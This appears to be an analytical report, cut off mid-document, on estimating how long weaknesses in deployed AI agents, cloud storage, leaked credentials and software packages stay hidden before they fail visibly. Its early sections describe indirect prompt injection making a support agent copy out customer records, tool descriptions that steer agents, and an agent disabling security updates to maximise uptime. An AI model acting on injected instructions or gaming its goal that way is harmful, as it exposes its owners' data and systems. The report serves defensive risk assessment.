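# Forecasting the lag between deployed AI agent risks and their visible failures

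## Hidden weaknesses, visible failures and the stages between them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching files, sending messages or changing database records. Organisations often give agents broader access than the job requires. A mistake in setting up an agent may cause trouble within an hour, in three years or never. The lag is the time between when such a weakness is introduced and when its consequences become known. Insurers, regulators and security teams all have reasons to want an advance estimate of it.

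Agents are too new to have a long track record, so forecasters start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to base a first estimate on. Cloud storage, web interfaces and shared software packages are the obvious candidates. But published figures for how long flaws stay hidden range from days to years, and much of that variation comes from people measuring different things under the same name.

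### What an agent deployment contains

An agent deployment is an AI model in use together with the tools, credentials, memory and data it can reach. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let the agent into other systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what a full description of an agent would include: its permissions, memory state, tool versions, links to other agents, code and dependencies, and the messages passed between its parts. Much of this changes while the agent runs.

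Connecting a model to each new tool used to take custom code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, offers a common interface instead. A small program called an MCP server connects the agent to a tool or data source and lists the available operations, each described in ordinary language. The model reads these descriptions to choose an operation, so text written by strangers can influence what the agent does. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that a tool can send instructions back to the model.

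That warning reflects a general problem with language models. A model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by writing text that gets the model to follow their instructions instead of the owner's. The attacker may type the text directly into the conversation or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in an email, web page or document that the agent will read later.

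Suppose a shop uses a support agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. The agent only needs to read one table of the shop's database, but the engineer gives it a credential that can read and change every table, because that credential already exists and creating a narrower one would take an afternoon. The agent works well and nobody complains. The credential is a latent weakness, a flaw in a running system that has not yet caused a visible failure. It is also part of the shop's security debt, the stock of weaknesses, known or unknown, that remain because someone put off fixing or looking for them.

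Such a weakness can be hard to notice even during an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only once, at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access. The attacker's payments and contract changes appear in the logs under the trusted agent's name and look legitimate.

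The shop's weakness is in its permissions. A weakness can also be in the configuration, as when an agent checks its authorisation once at start-up and keeps relying on the result after circumstances have changed. Or it can be in an outside component, such as a scheduling tool that someone connected without reviewing what it could do. Weaknesses in behaviour are harder to inspect. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they need reboots, leaving the server open to attack even though every permission is correct. Pustozerova and colleagues add that some weaknesses arise only at run time, from a combination of sub-agents, tools and data that never existed during testing. Each part may work as its maker intended. The lag is hard to measure for a weakness of this kind because there is no dated line of code or settings page to show when it began.

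Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures, which do harm at once, from latent ones, "the damaging consequences of which may lie dormant for a long time". Latent failures cause damage when they combine with a local trigger, such as the unusual cold on the night before the Challenger launch. Reason compared them to pathogens already present in a body. He argued that nobody can foresee all the triggers, but people with access to a system and knowledge of it can assess the pathogens. He also noted that the comparison would be of little use if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident. An auditor can identify an over-broad credential before it causes harm, but may not be able to identify a flaw that exists only in some unforeseen combination of tools.

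Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, studied the public inquiries into three disasters and identified an incubation stage, in which rigid beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders and breaches of regulations accumulate unnoticed until a precipitating event. All three accidents had been incubating for years, according to a passage from Turner's article reproduced in the review *Barry Turner*. Turner's sequence ends in disaster, but an auditor can report an agent's weakness, or the owner can retire the system, before a disaster occurs.

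### Seven events, in no fixed order

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) divides the life of a software vulnerability by five events: someone introduces it, someone finds it, someone discloses it to the public, the maker publishes a fix, and the last affected machine receives the fix. Two more events matter for agents: exploitation, when an attacker uses the weakness, and detection, when the defenders notice. The shop's credential could go through all seven events.

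| Day | Event | What happens at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Introduction | The engineer gives the agent the over-broad credential |
| 40 | Discovery | A colleague on the same team notices and files a ticket; nobody acts on it |
| 200 | Exploitation | An attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make the agent copy out customer records |
| 214 | Detection | The security department, a separate team, spots the traffic and traces it to the credential |
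| 216 | Fix | The engineer replaces the credential with a narrow one |
| 260 | Disclosure | The shop informs its customers |
| 300 | Complete repair | The last of the shop's other agents with the same credential gets a narrow one |

A visible failure is an event or finding, traced to the weakness, that becomes known outside the team running the system. Here it falls on day 214, so the lag is 214 days. The ticket of day 40 does not count, because the knowledge stayed inside the team. Dwell time, the time from an intruder's entry to its detection, is 14 days. A researcher working from public notices would report 260 days, and someone counting the shop's whole period of exposure would report 300. All these numbers are correct, and any of them might appear in a report as "time to discovery".

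Real histories often skip events or reorder them. If no attacker had come and the shop had retired the agent in its second year, the weakness would never have been exploited, detected or disclosed. In ordinary software, the fix usually comes before disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that order for about 86% of cases, the reverse for 6%, and no fix for 2%. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) reports that, for about 82% of vulnerabilities in Java packages in the Maven repository, a fixed version was available at disclosure. For the other 106, projects that relied on the package waited weeks or months for a fixed version after the flaw became public.

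Attackers can also exploit a vulnerability before it is announced. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before the patch is released. Many weaknesses in agents have practically no disclosure stage, because nobody issues a public advisory about one shop's credential.

### Why fourteen days and several years can both be right

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, meaning how long an intruder was inside before someone noticed, was 14 days. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases of North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies as staff. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws in widely used software last for about four years on average.

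The two kinds of figure start at different points. Mandiant measures dwell time from compromise to detection, which excludes the years a vulnerable system ran before the intruder arrived. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure from the code change that introduced the flaw to the one that removed it, whether or not anyone exploited it in between. A flaw can be four years old when an attacker first uses it, and the dwell time can still be two weeks. The shop's case is a smaller example, with 14 days inside a 214-day lag.

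Dwell time also depends on who reveals the intrusion. In Mandiant's cases, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, heard from an outside party 34% of the time, and heard from the attackers the remaining 14% of the time. That last share was 44% for ransomware, where the criminals have to announce themselves to get paid. SecurityWeek noted of the 2023 figures that ransomware lowers the median dwell time through attacks that succeeded. A falling dwell time is therefore weak evidence of better detection, and almost no evidence of how long an over-broad credential might go unnoticed before anyone tries it.

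### What a usable definition has to settle

An estimate of the lag is usable once it specifies the start event, the end event, the population and who must know about a failure for it to count as visible.

The start of a weakness is often harder to date than its end. One weakness may have several origins and several repairs, so Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first change that contributed to the flaw to the last change that repaired it. They count the whole period even if developers removed the flaw by accident and later brought it back. They date each change from when a developer recorded it, although users get it only when it joins the main version, because the difference averages about 20 days and the lifetimes run to years. Similar rules would suit agents. If the shop narrows its credential in spring and widens it again in summer, that is one weakness, dating from the first day.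 For a weakness that needs a particular combination of tools, a workable start date is the day the last necessary tool was added.

A start event must also leave a trace. In Mandiant's cases, intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, but organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. By the time the intrusions were detected, the record of how the intruder got in was gone. Some researchers avoid this problem by creating the start event themselves. They put a honeypot online, a decoy system that records who attacks it and how, and measure the time until the first attack. This measurement is precise, but the time to an attack is not the time to a visible failure.

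The end event depends on who must know. For the shop, it falls on day 40 if a colleague must know, day 214 if the security department must, and day 260 if the customers must.

The population is the set of cases that could have entered the count. Mandiant's consists of intrusions that somebody detected and then had the firm investigate, so it leaves out those still undetected. The sociologist Charles Perrow similarly complained, in a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that have not. For agents, the natural population would be every deployment with an over-broad credential, including those in which nothing has happened, but hardly anyone outside the organisations concerned can count them.

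Different users need different intervals. A security team needs the time from introduction to exploitation, which is how long it has to find the credential before an attacker does, and the dwell time, which helps it judge its own monitoring. In the shop's case, these were 200 days and 14 days. An insurer selling a one-year policy needs to forecast losses that lead to claims within the year. It measures time from the first day of cover, when the credential may already be old, and it must also count the insured agents that never fail, because their premiums help pay the claims for those that do.

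The law determines the interval a regulator measures. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that harm triggers this duty but compromise alone does not. The interval therefore ends at the first harm that meets the legal definition. The regulator's data exclude break-ins that cause no such harm, as well as near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The Act's logging rules set a minimum retention period of six months, though the EU has deferred them, along with the other requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. By day 214, a shop that kept logs for six months would have lost those from roughly the agent's first month.

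### Median, survival curve and discovery rate

Statisticians use a survival curve to describe the lags of many cases at once, including cases still hidden. The curve shows the share of weaknesses that remain undiscovered at each point in time. It falls as people discover weaknesses, and its steepness reflects the discovery rate, or hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a still-hidden weakness is discovered.

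Suppose that 1,000 shops issue an over-broad credential on the same day, and that the discovery rate is constant at 0.05 per month, or roughly a 5% chance of discovery in the next month for each credential still hidden. The share hidden after *t* months is then

S(*t*) = e^(−0.05*t*)

After one year 549 of the 1,000 credentials are still hidden, after two years 301, after three years 165, and after five years 50. The median lag, by which half of the credentials have surfaced, is ln 2 / 0.05, or 13.9 months. The mean is 1 / 0.05, or 20 months, because a few very old cases raise it. The median is also more useful in practice because an observer can calculate it once half of the weaknesses have surfaced, whereas the mean depends on the ones that surface last, or never.

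Counting too early makes the lag look shorter. At the end of the first year, the median lag among the 451 cases known by then would have been about five months instead of nearly fourteen. Statisticians call this bias right truncation. No record of agents is much older than a few years, so every early figure for them is open to it.

If the discovery rate is constant, a credential that has stayed hidden for three years is as likely to surface next month as one issued yesterday. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the curve a constant rate produces fits the lifetimes of software flaws well, which makes a constant rate a reasonable assumption for agents, but only as a starting point. Conspicuous weaknesses tend to surface first, so the discovery rate among those that remain may fall with time. It could also jump if a new prompt injection technique worked against many agents at once and exposed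 credentials of every age in the same week. A forecaster who expects such a change will look for a leading indicator, a measurement that moves before failures become visible and helps to predict them. The number of attackers probing for agents of a given kind might be one.

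## How long cloud misconfigurations and exposed APIs stayed hidden

Companies rented storage and computing power from cloud providers long before they deployed agents, and the public record of their mistakes is fairly extensive. In a typical case, an employee configures a storage bucket (a folder on the provider's servers) so that anyone on the internet can read it. Like the shop's over-broad credential, the mistake causes no trouble at first, although an auditor could find it in minutes by opening the right settings page.

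To measure the lag in such a case, a forecaster needs the date someone changed the setting or code and the date someone noticed the flaw. It also matters who noticed and whether anyone had exploited the flaw by then, because a theft often leads investigators to the flaw that allowed it, while an unexploited flaw stays hidden until someone looks for it. Companies usually publish the date of discovery, but the date of the change is often missing. Without it, a forecaster can at best calculate the dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery.

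### Toyota's nine years

On 12 May 2023 Toyota announced that a setting error had left the vehicle data of about 2.15 million users in Japan open to the public, according to Inquirer Technology's *Toyota flags possible leak of over 2 million users' vehicle data* (2023). The data included chassis numbers and the locations of cars at given times. SC Media's *Over 2.1M Toyota Japan customers' data exposed in decade-long breach* dates the exposure from 6 November 2013 to 17 April 2023, which is 3,449 days, or about nine years and five months.

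That period ends on the day the data stopped being accessible, a proxy for the day somebody noticed. The public learned of the exposure 25 days later. Such differences hardly matter over nine years, but they would for a weakness that lasted a month.

The start date needs more care. Toyota's *再発防止策のご報告* (2023), a July report on preventing a repeat, describes two mistakes. An employee who misunderstood the settings made a cloud server public, and staff stored personal data on servers that were already public. The weakness dates from the settings change if the server already held customer data, but from the upload if the data was added later, possibly years after the change. The report gives no dates for either mistake, so anyone who uses the case has to state which start they assume.

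One employee could make a server public without anyone's approval. The exposure lasted because Toyota Connected, the contractor that ran the servers, had no check that would have caught the error, and neither the people who later managed the servers nor their coworkers noticed it. Toyota had given the contractor rules on handling data but had not adequately checked that its staff followed them.

The kind of data exposed probably also affected how long the leak stayed hidden. In SANS's *Toyota Discloses Decade-long Data Leak* (2023), an editor at the security training institute said the data was not very useful for cyberattacks. If criminals have little reason to take data, no fraud or ransom demand will alert its owner. Toyota reported no evidence of misuse, but a 2023 search for stolen copies cannot rule out that somebody read the data in 2015.

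After the announcement, Toyota examined all the cloud environments that Toyota Connected managed and, on 31 May 2023, disclosed two more exposures. Data from a map-updating service, covering about 260,000 customers in Japan, had been accessible since 9 February 2015. Files on customers in parts of Asia and Oceania, including names, addresses and phone numbers, had been accessible since October 2016. SC Media also reports that video recorded outside the vehicles had been accessible since 14 November 2016.

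The four exposures at one company shared a contractor and a lack of checks, and all came to light within about two months, so they are not independent observations. A constant discovery rate does not fit this pattern. The rate was close to zero for years and then very high for a few weeks, because one discovery prompted a search for others. Flaws in agents may well come to light in clusters too when one team sets up many agents from the same template.

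### Twenty-four days and thirty-five months at Microsoft

Two cases at Microsoft have unusually exact dates for both the exposure and its discovery. In the first, a change to network rules on 5 December 2019 exposed a database of customer-support records. Bob Diachenko, a security researcher who looks for open databases, found it 24 days later, on 29 December, and Microsoft closed it within two days. In January 2020 Microsoft said it had found no malicious use.

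The other case began on 20 July 2020, when Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link on the code-sharing site GitHub so that outsiders could download image-recognition models. The link's access token opened the entire storage account, not just the models, and let visitors change files as well as read them. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. The security firm Wiz reported the problem to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, 35 months after the link went up, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Of the cloud cases here, this one is most like the shop's credential.

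Outsiders found both weaknesses on the public internet, but they probably found the open database sooner because it was easier to recognise. Specialised search engines constantly scan the internet for open databases, and one had indexed Microsoft's the day before Diachenko found it. An over-broad link looks like any other working link until someone tests what else it opens. The person who renewed the token in 2021 evidently did not test it.

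### Endpoints missing from the inventory

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program request data or actions from another. Each address that accepts such requests is an endpoint. A large company may have thousands of endpoints and lose track of some. A developer may put an endpoint online without documenting it. A project may end while its endpoint keeps running. Or a company may release a new version of an API and leave the old one up for customers who have not switched, but apply security fixes only to the new one.

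Companies miss these endpoints because each source they use to compile an inventory is incomplete. Documentation leaves out undocumented endpoints, traffic records leave out unused ones, and the gateway that screens incoming requests leaves out any that bypass it. Searching the source code finds the program but not necessarily every address where it runs, so someone may repair a flaw at one address and wrongly assume it is fixed everywhere.

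Optus, an Australian telecoms company, lost the personal data of about 9.5 million people in September 2022. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the industry regulator, sued Optus and set out a chronology in its court filing. According to iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*, ACMA alleges that Optus had controls on who could use an API but accidentally weakened one of them with a code change. Optus confirmed the coding error but said it would defend the case.

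CPO Magazine dates the faulty update to September 2018. It affected the main website and a subdomain, a separate address under the same name, which Optus connected to the internet in June 2020. Optus noticed the error on the main site in August 2021 and fixed it there, but not on the subdomain, which nobody was using. According to ACMA's statement, an attacker took data through the subdomain between 17 and 20 September 2022. Optus took the endpoint offline on 21 September.

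Optus found the coding error on the main site after about three years, but the same error stayed hidden on the subdomain for four years, until an attacker found it.

The four-year figure also depends on the choice of start date. The subdomain could not be reached from the internet until June 2020, so attackers had only 27 of the 48 months to find it. Croft (2024), in *ACMA says coding error to blame for Optus cyber attack*, reports that the API was vulnerable through both addresses from 20 April 2017, but that date is before the faulty update and is more likely when Optus set up the API. OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus* describes a separate case in which the privacy regulator alleges a failure to protect customers starting on 17 October 2019, a date that matches none of the technical events. Depending on which document supplied the start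 date, a forecaster could calculate a lag of anywhere from 27 to 65 months.

ACMA says Optus could have caught the error when it reviewed and released the update, when it connected the subdomain to the internet, or when it repaired the main site. TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* quotes the regulator's complaint that the subdomain was left "dormant and vulnerable to attack for two years" although Optus had no need for it. The third occasion is the most instructive because, from August 2021, Optus knew about the error and how to fix it, and had thirteen months to look for other copies. The privacy regulator now advises organisations to make someone clearly responsible for every internet-facing domain.

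Facebook's 2018 token flaw surfaced faster. Attackers stole tokens, the digital keys that keep users logged in, from about 30 million accounts. According to Facebook, the flaw came from three bugs acting together, and a July 2017 change to the video uploader completed the combination. The company saw an unusual rise in activity on 14 September 2018 and recognised an attack on 25 September, about 14 months after that change. No single bug would have been enough, so this is an older example of the combined weaknesses that Pustozerova and colleagues expect in agents.

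The lag cannot be calculated for the breach at T-Mobile's American business, because the company did not disclose when the API involved first became open to this kind of abuse. T-Mobile told the US securities regulator in January 2023 that someone had been taking customer data through the API since about 25 November 2022. It noticed on 5 January, 41 days later, by which time the intruder had data on about 37 million accounts. Those 41 days are the dwell time, which runs from the start of the intrusion to its detection. The API could have been open to abuse for weeks or years before that.

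The table puts the cases together. For Toyota, the end date is when access closed.

| Case | Start | End | Interval | Who noticed | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toyota, vehicle data | 6 Nov 2013 | 17 Apr 2023 | 9 years 5 months | Not stated | None found |
| Toyota, map service | 9 Feb 2015 | 12 May 2023 | 8 years 3 months | Toyota's follow-up audit | None found |
| Toyota, overseas files | Oct 2016 | May 2023 | About 6 years 7 months | Toyota's follow-up audit | None found |
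| Toyota, video | 14 Nov 2016 | 4 Apr 2023 | 6 years 5 months | Not stated | None reported |
| Microsoft, storage token | 20 Jul 2020 | 22 Jun 2023 | 2 years 11 months | Security firm | None reported |
| Microsoft, support records | 5 Dec 2019 | 29 Dec 2019 | 24 days | Outside researcher | None found |
| Optus, main site | Sep 2018 | Aug 2021 | About 3 years | Optus | None alleged |
| Optus, subdomain | Sep 2018 | Sep 2022 | 4 years | Not stated | Yes |
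| Facebook, login tokens | Jul 2017 | 25 Sep 2018 | About 14 months | Facebook | Yes |
| T-Mobile, customer API | Unknown | 5 Jan 2023 | Unknown; 41 days from first theft | T-Mobile | Yes |

A median calculated from this table would be misleading. The table includes only cases that became news, and a ten-year exposure is more likely to make the news than a ten-day one. The SANS editor complained that a detection time like Toyota's distorts an organisation's metrics, and it distorts a collection of cases just as badly. Microsoft's 24-day exposure drew public attention because the company is well known and the database was huge. Thousands of similar mistakes at smaller firms presumably ended within a day, when a colleague noticed and changed the setting back. The table does show that lags of several years happen even in large companies with security departments.

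### What scans of open buckets can measure

Systematic scans avoid the bias towards famous cases, because the researchers decide what to count before they know how any case turned out. But a scan that finds an open storage bucket usually cannot show when it was opened.

A cloud storage bucket's web address contains a name chosen by its owner. To find an open bucket, an outsider has to guess the name or come across it in another source, such as the public records that link domain names to servers. A bucket with an obvious name, such as the company's own, should therefore usually be found much sooner than one with a long random name, even if both have the same faulty setting. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) studied which methods strangers use by setting up decoy buckets, varying their names and leaking some of the names to other data sources. It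 also notes that the press had attributed several large breaches to misconfigured buckets, but nobody had documented how the attackers found them.

*Stratosphere* (2023), a large scan using data from 2020, comes closer to measuring how long misconfigurations lasted. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, buckets created or last updated within the past year were on average four times as likely to be vulnerable as those from ten years earlier. People may have been setting up buckets more carelessly in 2020 than in 2010. Or they may always have been careless, and owners had closed or deleted most of the vulnerable old buckets by the time of the scan. In that case, the ratio reflects a decade of slow discovery. A single scan cannot show which explanation is right, though repeated scans of the same buckets could.

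*Stratosphere* also found that strangers had uploaded 7,475 warning messages to 4,769 public buckets, about 3% of all those in the scan. At least one outsider had already found, tested and pointed out the weakness in each of these buckets, and they were still open. Attackers showed less interest than one might expect. Nobody tried to write to the decoy buckets that the researchers had left writable, though on two occasions a visitor apparently opened the files by hand. An open bucket can evidently go a long time without an incident, which is one way a lag reaches nine years.

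### How long leaked credentials keep working

Credentials are the best-measured part of this record and the most relevant to agents, which cannot reach any tool without them. Developers often write a password or key directly into a program and then publish the program.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about ten million websites for keys to 14 services, including AWS, the payment company Stripe and OpenAI. They began with a September 2025 archive of everything a browser downloads when it opens each site's front page. Software picked out some two million strings that looked like keys. The researchers tried each one with a harmless request to the relevant service, and 1,748 worked. One belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system, and gave full control over several of its cloud services. Another had full access, although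 its owner, a developer of firmware for radio transmitters, told the researchers that it could only read public files.

To find out how long each key had been exposed, the team looked for its first 15 characters in older copies of the same pages, going back five years. Exposures lasted 12 months on average and ranged from one month to 60. About 10% of the exposures ended within the first month.

The sample contains only keys that still worked in September 2025, so it omits, for example, a key that its owner cancelled after a week. The exposures were still going on, so their full lengths are unknown, and the 60-month maximum is only as far back as the team looked. OpenAI's keys had short exposures, but the company only began offering its service widely during the period under study, which left little time for long ones. This is a case of right truncation. Statisticians can correct for much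 of this, but 12 months is not a reliable estimate of the typical life of a leaked key.

GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, scans code that developers publish on GitHub and tests the keys it finds. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of the credentials the company had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

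GitGuardian found that most leaked keys still worked three to four years later, while Demir and colleagues found that keys stayed visible on web pages for an average of 12 months. These figures differ mostly because one study measured how long a key worked and the other how long it was visible. Owners often delete a key from view without cancelling it, so anyone who has already copied it can still use it.

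Neither study measures the kind of lag that lasted 214 days at the shop. GitGuardian emails the author of the code as soon as it detects a leaked key, and it sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. At that point someone outside the team knows about the weakness, so the lag has ended, perhaps within minutes. The years that follow are a delay in repair, which GitGuardian attributes to the difficulty of replacing a key that people have copied into build systems, container images and other teams' code. Many owners leave the key alone because changing it might break something. A weakness can therefore have a short lag and still stay exposed for years.

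GitGuardian also publishes the share of keys still working by the year in which they leaked.

| Year of leak | Still working |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who cancel their keys seem to do so early. Among the keys from 2025, 23% stopped working within about a year at most, and the share was only 13 percentage points higher for keys three years older. Of the 2022 keys still working in January 2025, only about one in twelve had stopped a year later. These figures are a reason to doubt that the constant rate that fits software flaws will also fit credentials, although the comparison between years is rough because the mix of services has changed.

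GitGuardian's totals need more caution than its percentages. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that the totals are a vendor's measurement, not a census, since they depend on what the detectors recognise and how the firm counts duplicates and checks validity. GitGuardian reported 23.8 million new credentials in public code for 2024 and 28.65 million for 2025. It called this an increase of 34%, although the published totals differ by only about 21%. Presumably it recounted the earlier year. It also added 105 detectors during 2025, so part of any increase may come from better detection.

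Some of the new leaks come from agent deployments. In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 credentials in public MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them worked when the firm tested them.

### What shortened exposure

Exposures end sooner when someone tells the owner. Demir and colleagues emailed the operators of the affected sites, then checked the pages and the keys every day. Within 14 days, visible exposures fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, compared with an estimated 10% a month without intervention. The experiment had no control group of uninformed owners, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Working keys fell by less, from 1,175 to 865, or 26%.

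Nearly six months later, the number of working keys had fallen to 660, but visible exposures had climbed back to 1,019. The researchers think developers had republished keys by accident. For example, someone may delete a key from a live page but leave it in the program that builds the page. Of the exposures in JavaScript, the code that runs in visitors' browsers, 62% were in bundles that such programs generate. A company that checks only the code its developers write could miss these exposures both before and after the repair.

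Site owners were hard to contact. Of 9,746 emails, 58% bounced, and the team reached only 71% of the sites even after looking up some addresses by hand.

The warnings that strangers left in open buckets had a weaker effect. According to *Stratosphere*, owners of buckets with a warning from 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to close or delete them within a month as owners of other public buckets last updated that year. A text file in a folder that nobody opens is easy to overlook. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, so the effect of the warnings may have been even smaller.

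Some cloud providers automatically disable a key when it turns up in public, without waiting for the owner to act. Demir and colleagues suggest this as one reason AWS and Azure keys had shorter exposures than keys for the messaging service Slack. Expiry dates can also end an exposure, even if nobody has noticed the leak. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys, some of which belonged to the certificates that prove a website's identity. About half of those keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid by September 2025. Microsoft's storage token would have expired after 15 months if nobody had extended it by thirty years.

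Safer default settings are probably the most important change, but their effect is hard to measure. Amazon introduced an option to block all public access to a bucket in 2018. Since April 2023 it has applied the block to every new bucket, and owners who want a public bucket have to turn it off. *Stratosphere*'s data come from 2020, when the option had existed for about two years. Recent buckets were still four times as likely to be vulnerable as old ones, which suggests that offering a safe setting does much less than making it the default. The 2020 scan can only provide a baseline for the 2023 change. To measure the effect of that change, researchers could scan existing buckets and compare the share that is open among those created just before and just after April 2023. A sudden drop at that date would be hard to explain by anything other than the new default.

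Even a very effective default prevents only new weaknesses, so a server that someone opened in 2013 stays open. As fewer new cases arise, old ones make up more of what investigators find, and the average lag among discovered cases could rise for several years while the problem shrinks. Toyota addressed both new and old weaknesses by making it technically impossible to publish a server that broke its rules and by installing a tool that continuously checks its existing servers.

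GitHub has made a similar change for credentials. Its push protection blocks code containing a recognisable key before the code becomes public, and it has been on by default for public projects since 2024. GitGuardian partly credits it for the number of leaked credentials per project staying stable while the amount of code has grown quickly, though this is the firm's interpretation of the trend rather than a measurement of the effect. The protection also depends on GitHub recognising a company's key format, which takes time when the company is new. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek in 2025.

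Some of the defaults for agents still make keys easy to expose. GitGuardian found that the setup guides for several popular MCP servers tell developers to put the key directly in the configuration file, which they may then publish with the rest of their code.

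## How long software flaws and supply-chain compromises stayed hidden

Shared packages, maintained by volunteers or other firms, make up 80% or more of the code in most applications, according to GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021). A program that uses a package inherits its flaws, most of which programmers introduce by accident. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker plants malicious code in a package or product that other people trust.

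Accidental and planted flaws need separate estimates. An accidental flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it and works out how to use it, which may take years. Lohn (2018) points out in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* that whoever plants code probably has a use for it ready from the start. Early use gives defenders something to notice, but the attacker has also chosen where to hide the code. Public databases mix the two kinds, so an average over all advisories describes neither well. In a sample of 521 security advisories, GitHub found that 17% concerned malicious code, but these caused only 0.2% of the alerts it sent to developers because few people used the packages.

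### Accidental flaws in eleven large projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues provide the best measurement of how long accidental flaws last. The constant discovery rate for the shops' credentials came from their exponential curve. They collected 5,914 flaws from CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. They could estimate lifetimes for 5,436 of the flaws.

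The date of a repair is easy to find, because developers record every change to the code. To estimate when a flaw began, the team looked up when the lines that the repair removed, and the lines next to those it added, had last been changed before the repair. They averaged the dates of these changes, weighting each by the number of lines it accounted for. If three lines dated from 2012 and one from 2016, the estimate would be 2013.

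They checked the method on 1,171 flaws whose origin developers or researchers had already traced. It overestimated the flaws' true average lifetime of 1,248 days by 117 days. An earlier method, which took the most recent candidate date, underestimated it by 347 days. The estimate for any single flaw is close to useless because the errors have a standard deviation of over 900 days, but errors in opposite directions largely cancel out when averaged over a group. The team put the margin of error at about 395 days for an average over 20 flaws and 176 days for an average over 100, and did not report averages for groups smaller than 20.

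The flaws had a mean lifetime of 1,501 days and a median of 1,078. Project means ranged from 758 days for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to 3,169 for Tcpdump, a tool that records network traffic. Linux averaged 1,733 days and OpenSSL 2,602. Chromium, Firefox and Linux accounted for about 77% of the flaws, so the overall mean mostly reflects those three. Counting each of the 11 projects equally gives a mean of 1,943 days.

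In the exponential curve that the team fitted, the share of flaws still in the code after *t* days is

S(*t*) = e^(−*t*/1501)

The curve's median is 1,041 days, close to the observed 1,078. It fits very well up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94% of the flaws. Very long lifetimes are rarer than the curve predicts, partly because much of the code is not old enough to contain them. A mean of 1,501 days implies that a flaw's lifetime has about a 22% chance of ending in any given year. The same calculation gives 38% for Chromium and 11% for Tcpdump, so forecasters should use a project's own rate when they know which project the flaw is in.

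How long a flaw stays hidden depends much less on its type than on the project it is in. Some types appeared to last longer than others in the pooled data, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Firefox or Chromium alone. Those types appeared to last longer because they were more common in projects where all flaws last long.

All these rates come from flaws that somebody eventually found and repaired. Flaws that are still hidden would lower them by an unknown amount.

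### Why the average keeps rising

The average age of the flaws that developers repaired rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers introduce flaws at least as fast as they remove them, while the code as a whole gets older, than that they are introducing fewer flaws and working through a backlog. If developers were working through a backlog, young flaws should make up a shrinking share of the repairs, and the distribution of ages should change shape. The researchers found that it stayed exponential while its mean grew.

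In young projects, right truncation also explains part of the rise. Google released Chromium in 2008, so in 2012 nobody could have found a ten-year-old flaw in it.

The team tested whether fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, had shortened the lifetimes of flaws. Modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016 and are especially good at finding errors in how a program handles memory. In Linux, however, the average lifetime of memory flaws followed the same trend as that of all other flaws from 2011 to 2020. The team had expected it to rise at first, as fuzzers turned up very old flaws, and then to fall.

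This result is weaker evidence against fuzzing than it looks. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by one fuzzer, syzkaller, but most never received a CVE number, often because the fix came before the next release, so the data omit the quickest successes. One round of fuzzing also does not find every flaw. Researchers reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB drivers in 2017 and another in 2019, after improving their methods, and two of the five oldest flaws in the checked sample were USB flaws about 13 years old. A new search method, including search by AI, may raise the average age of discovered flaws for years before lowering it.

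### Other clocks, from five weeks to seven years

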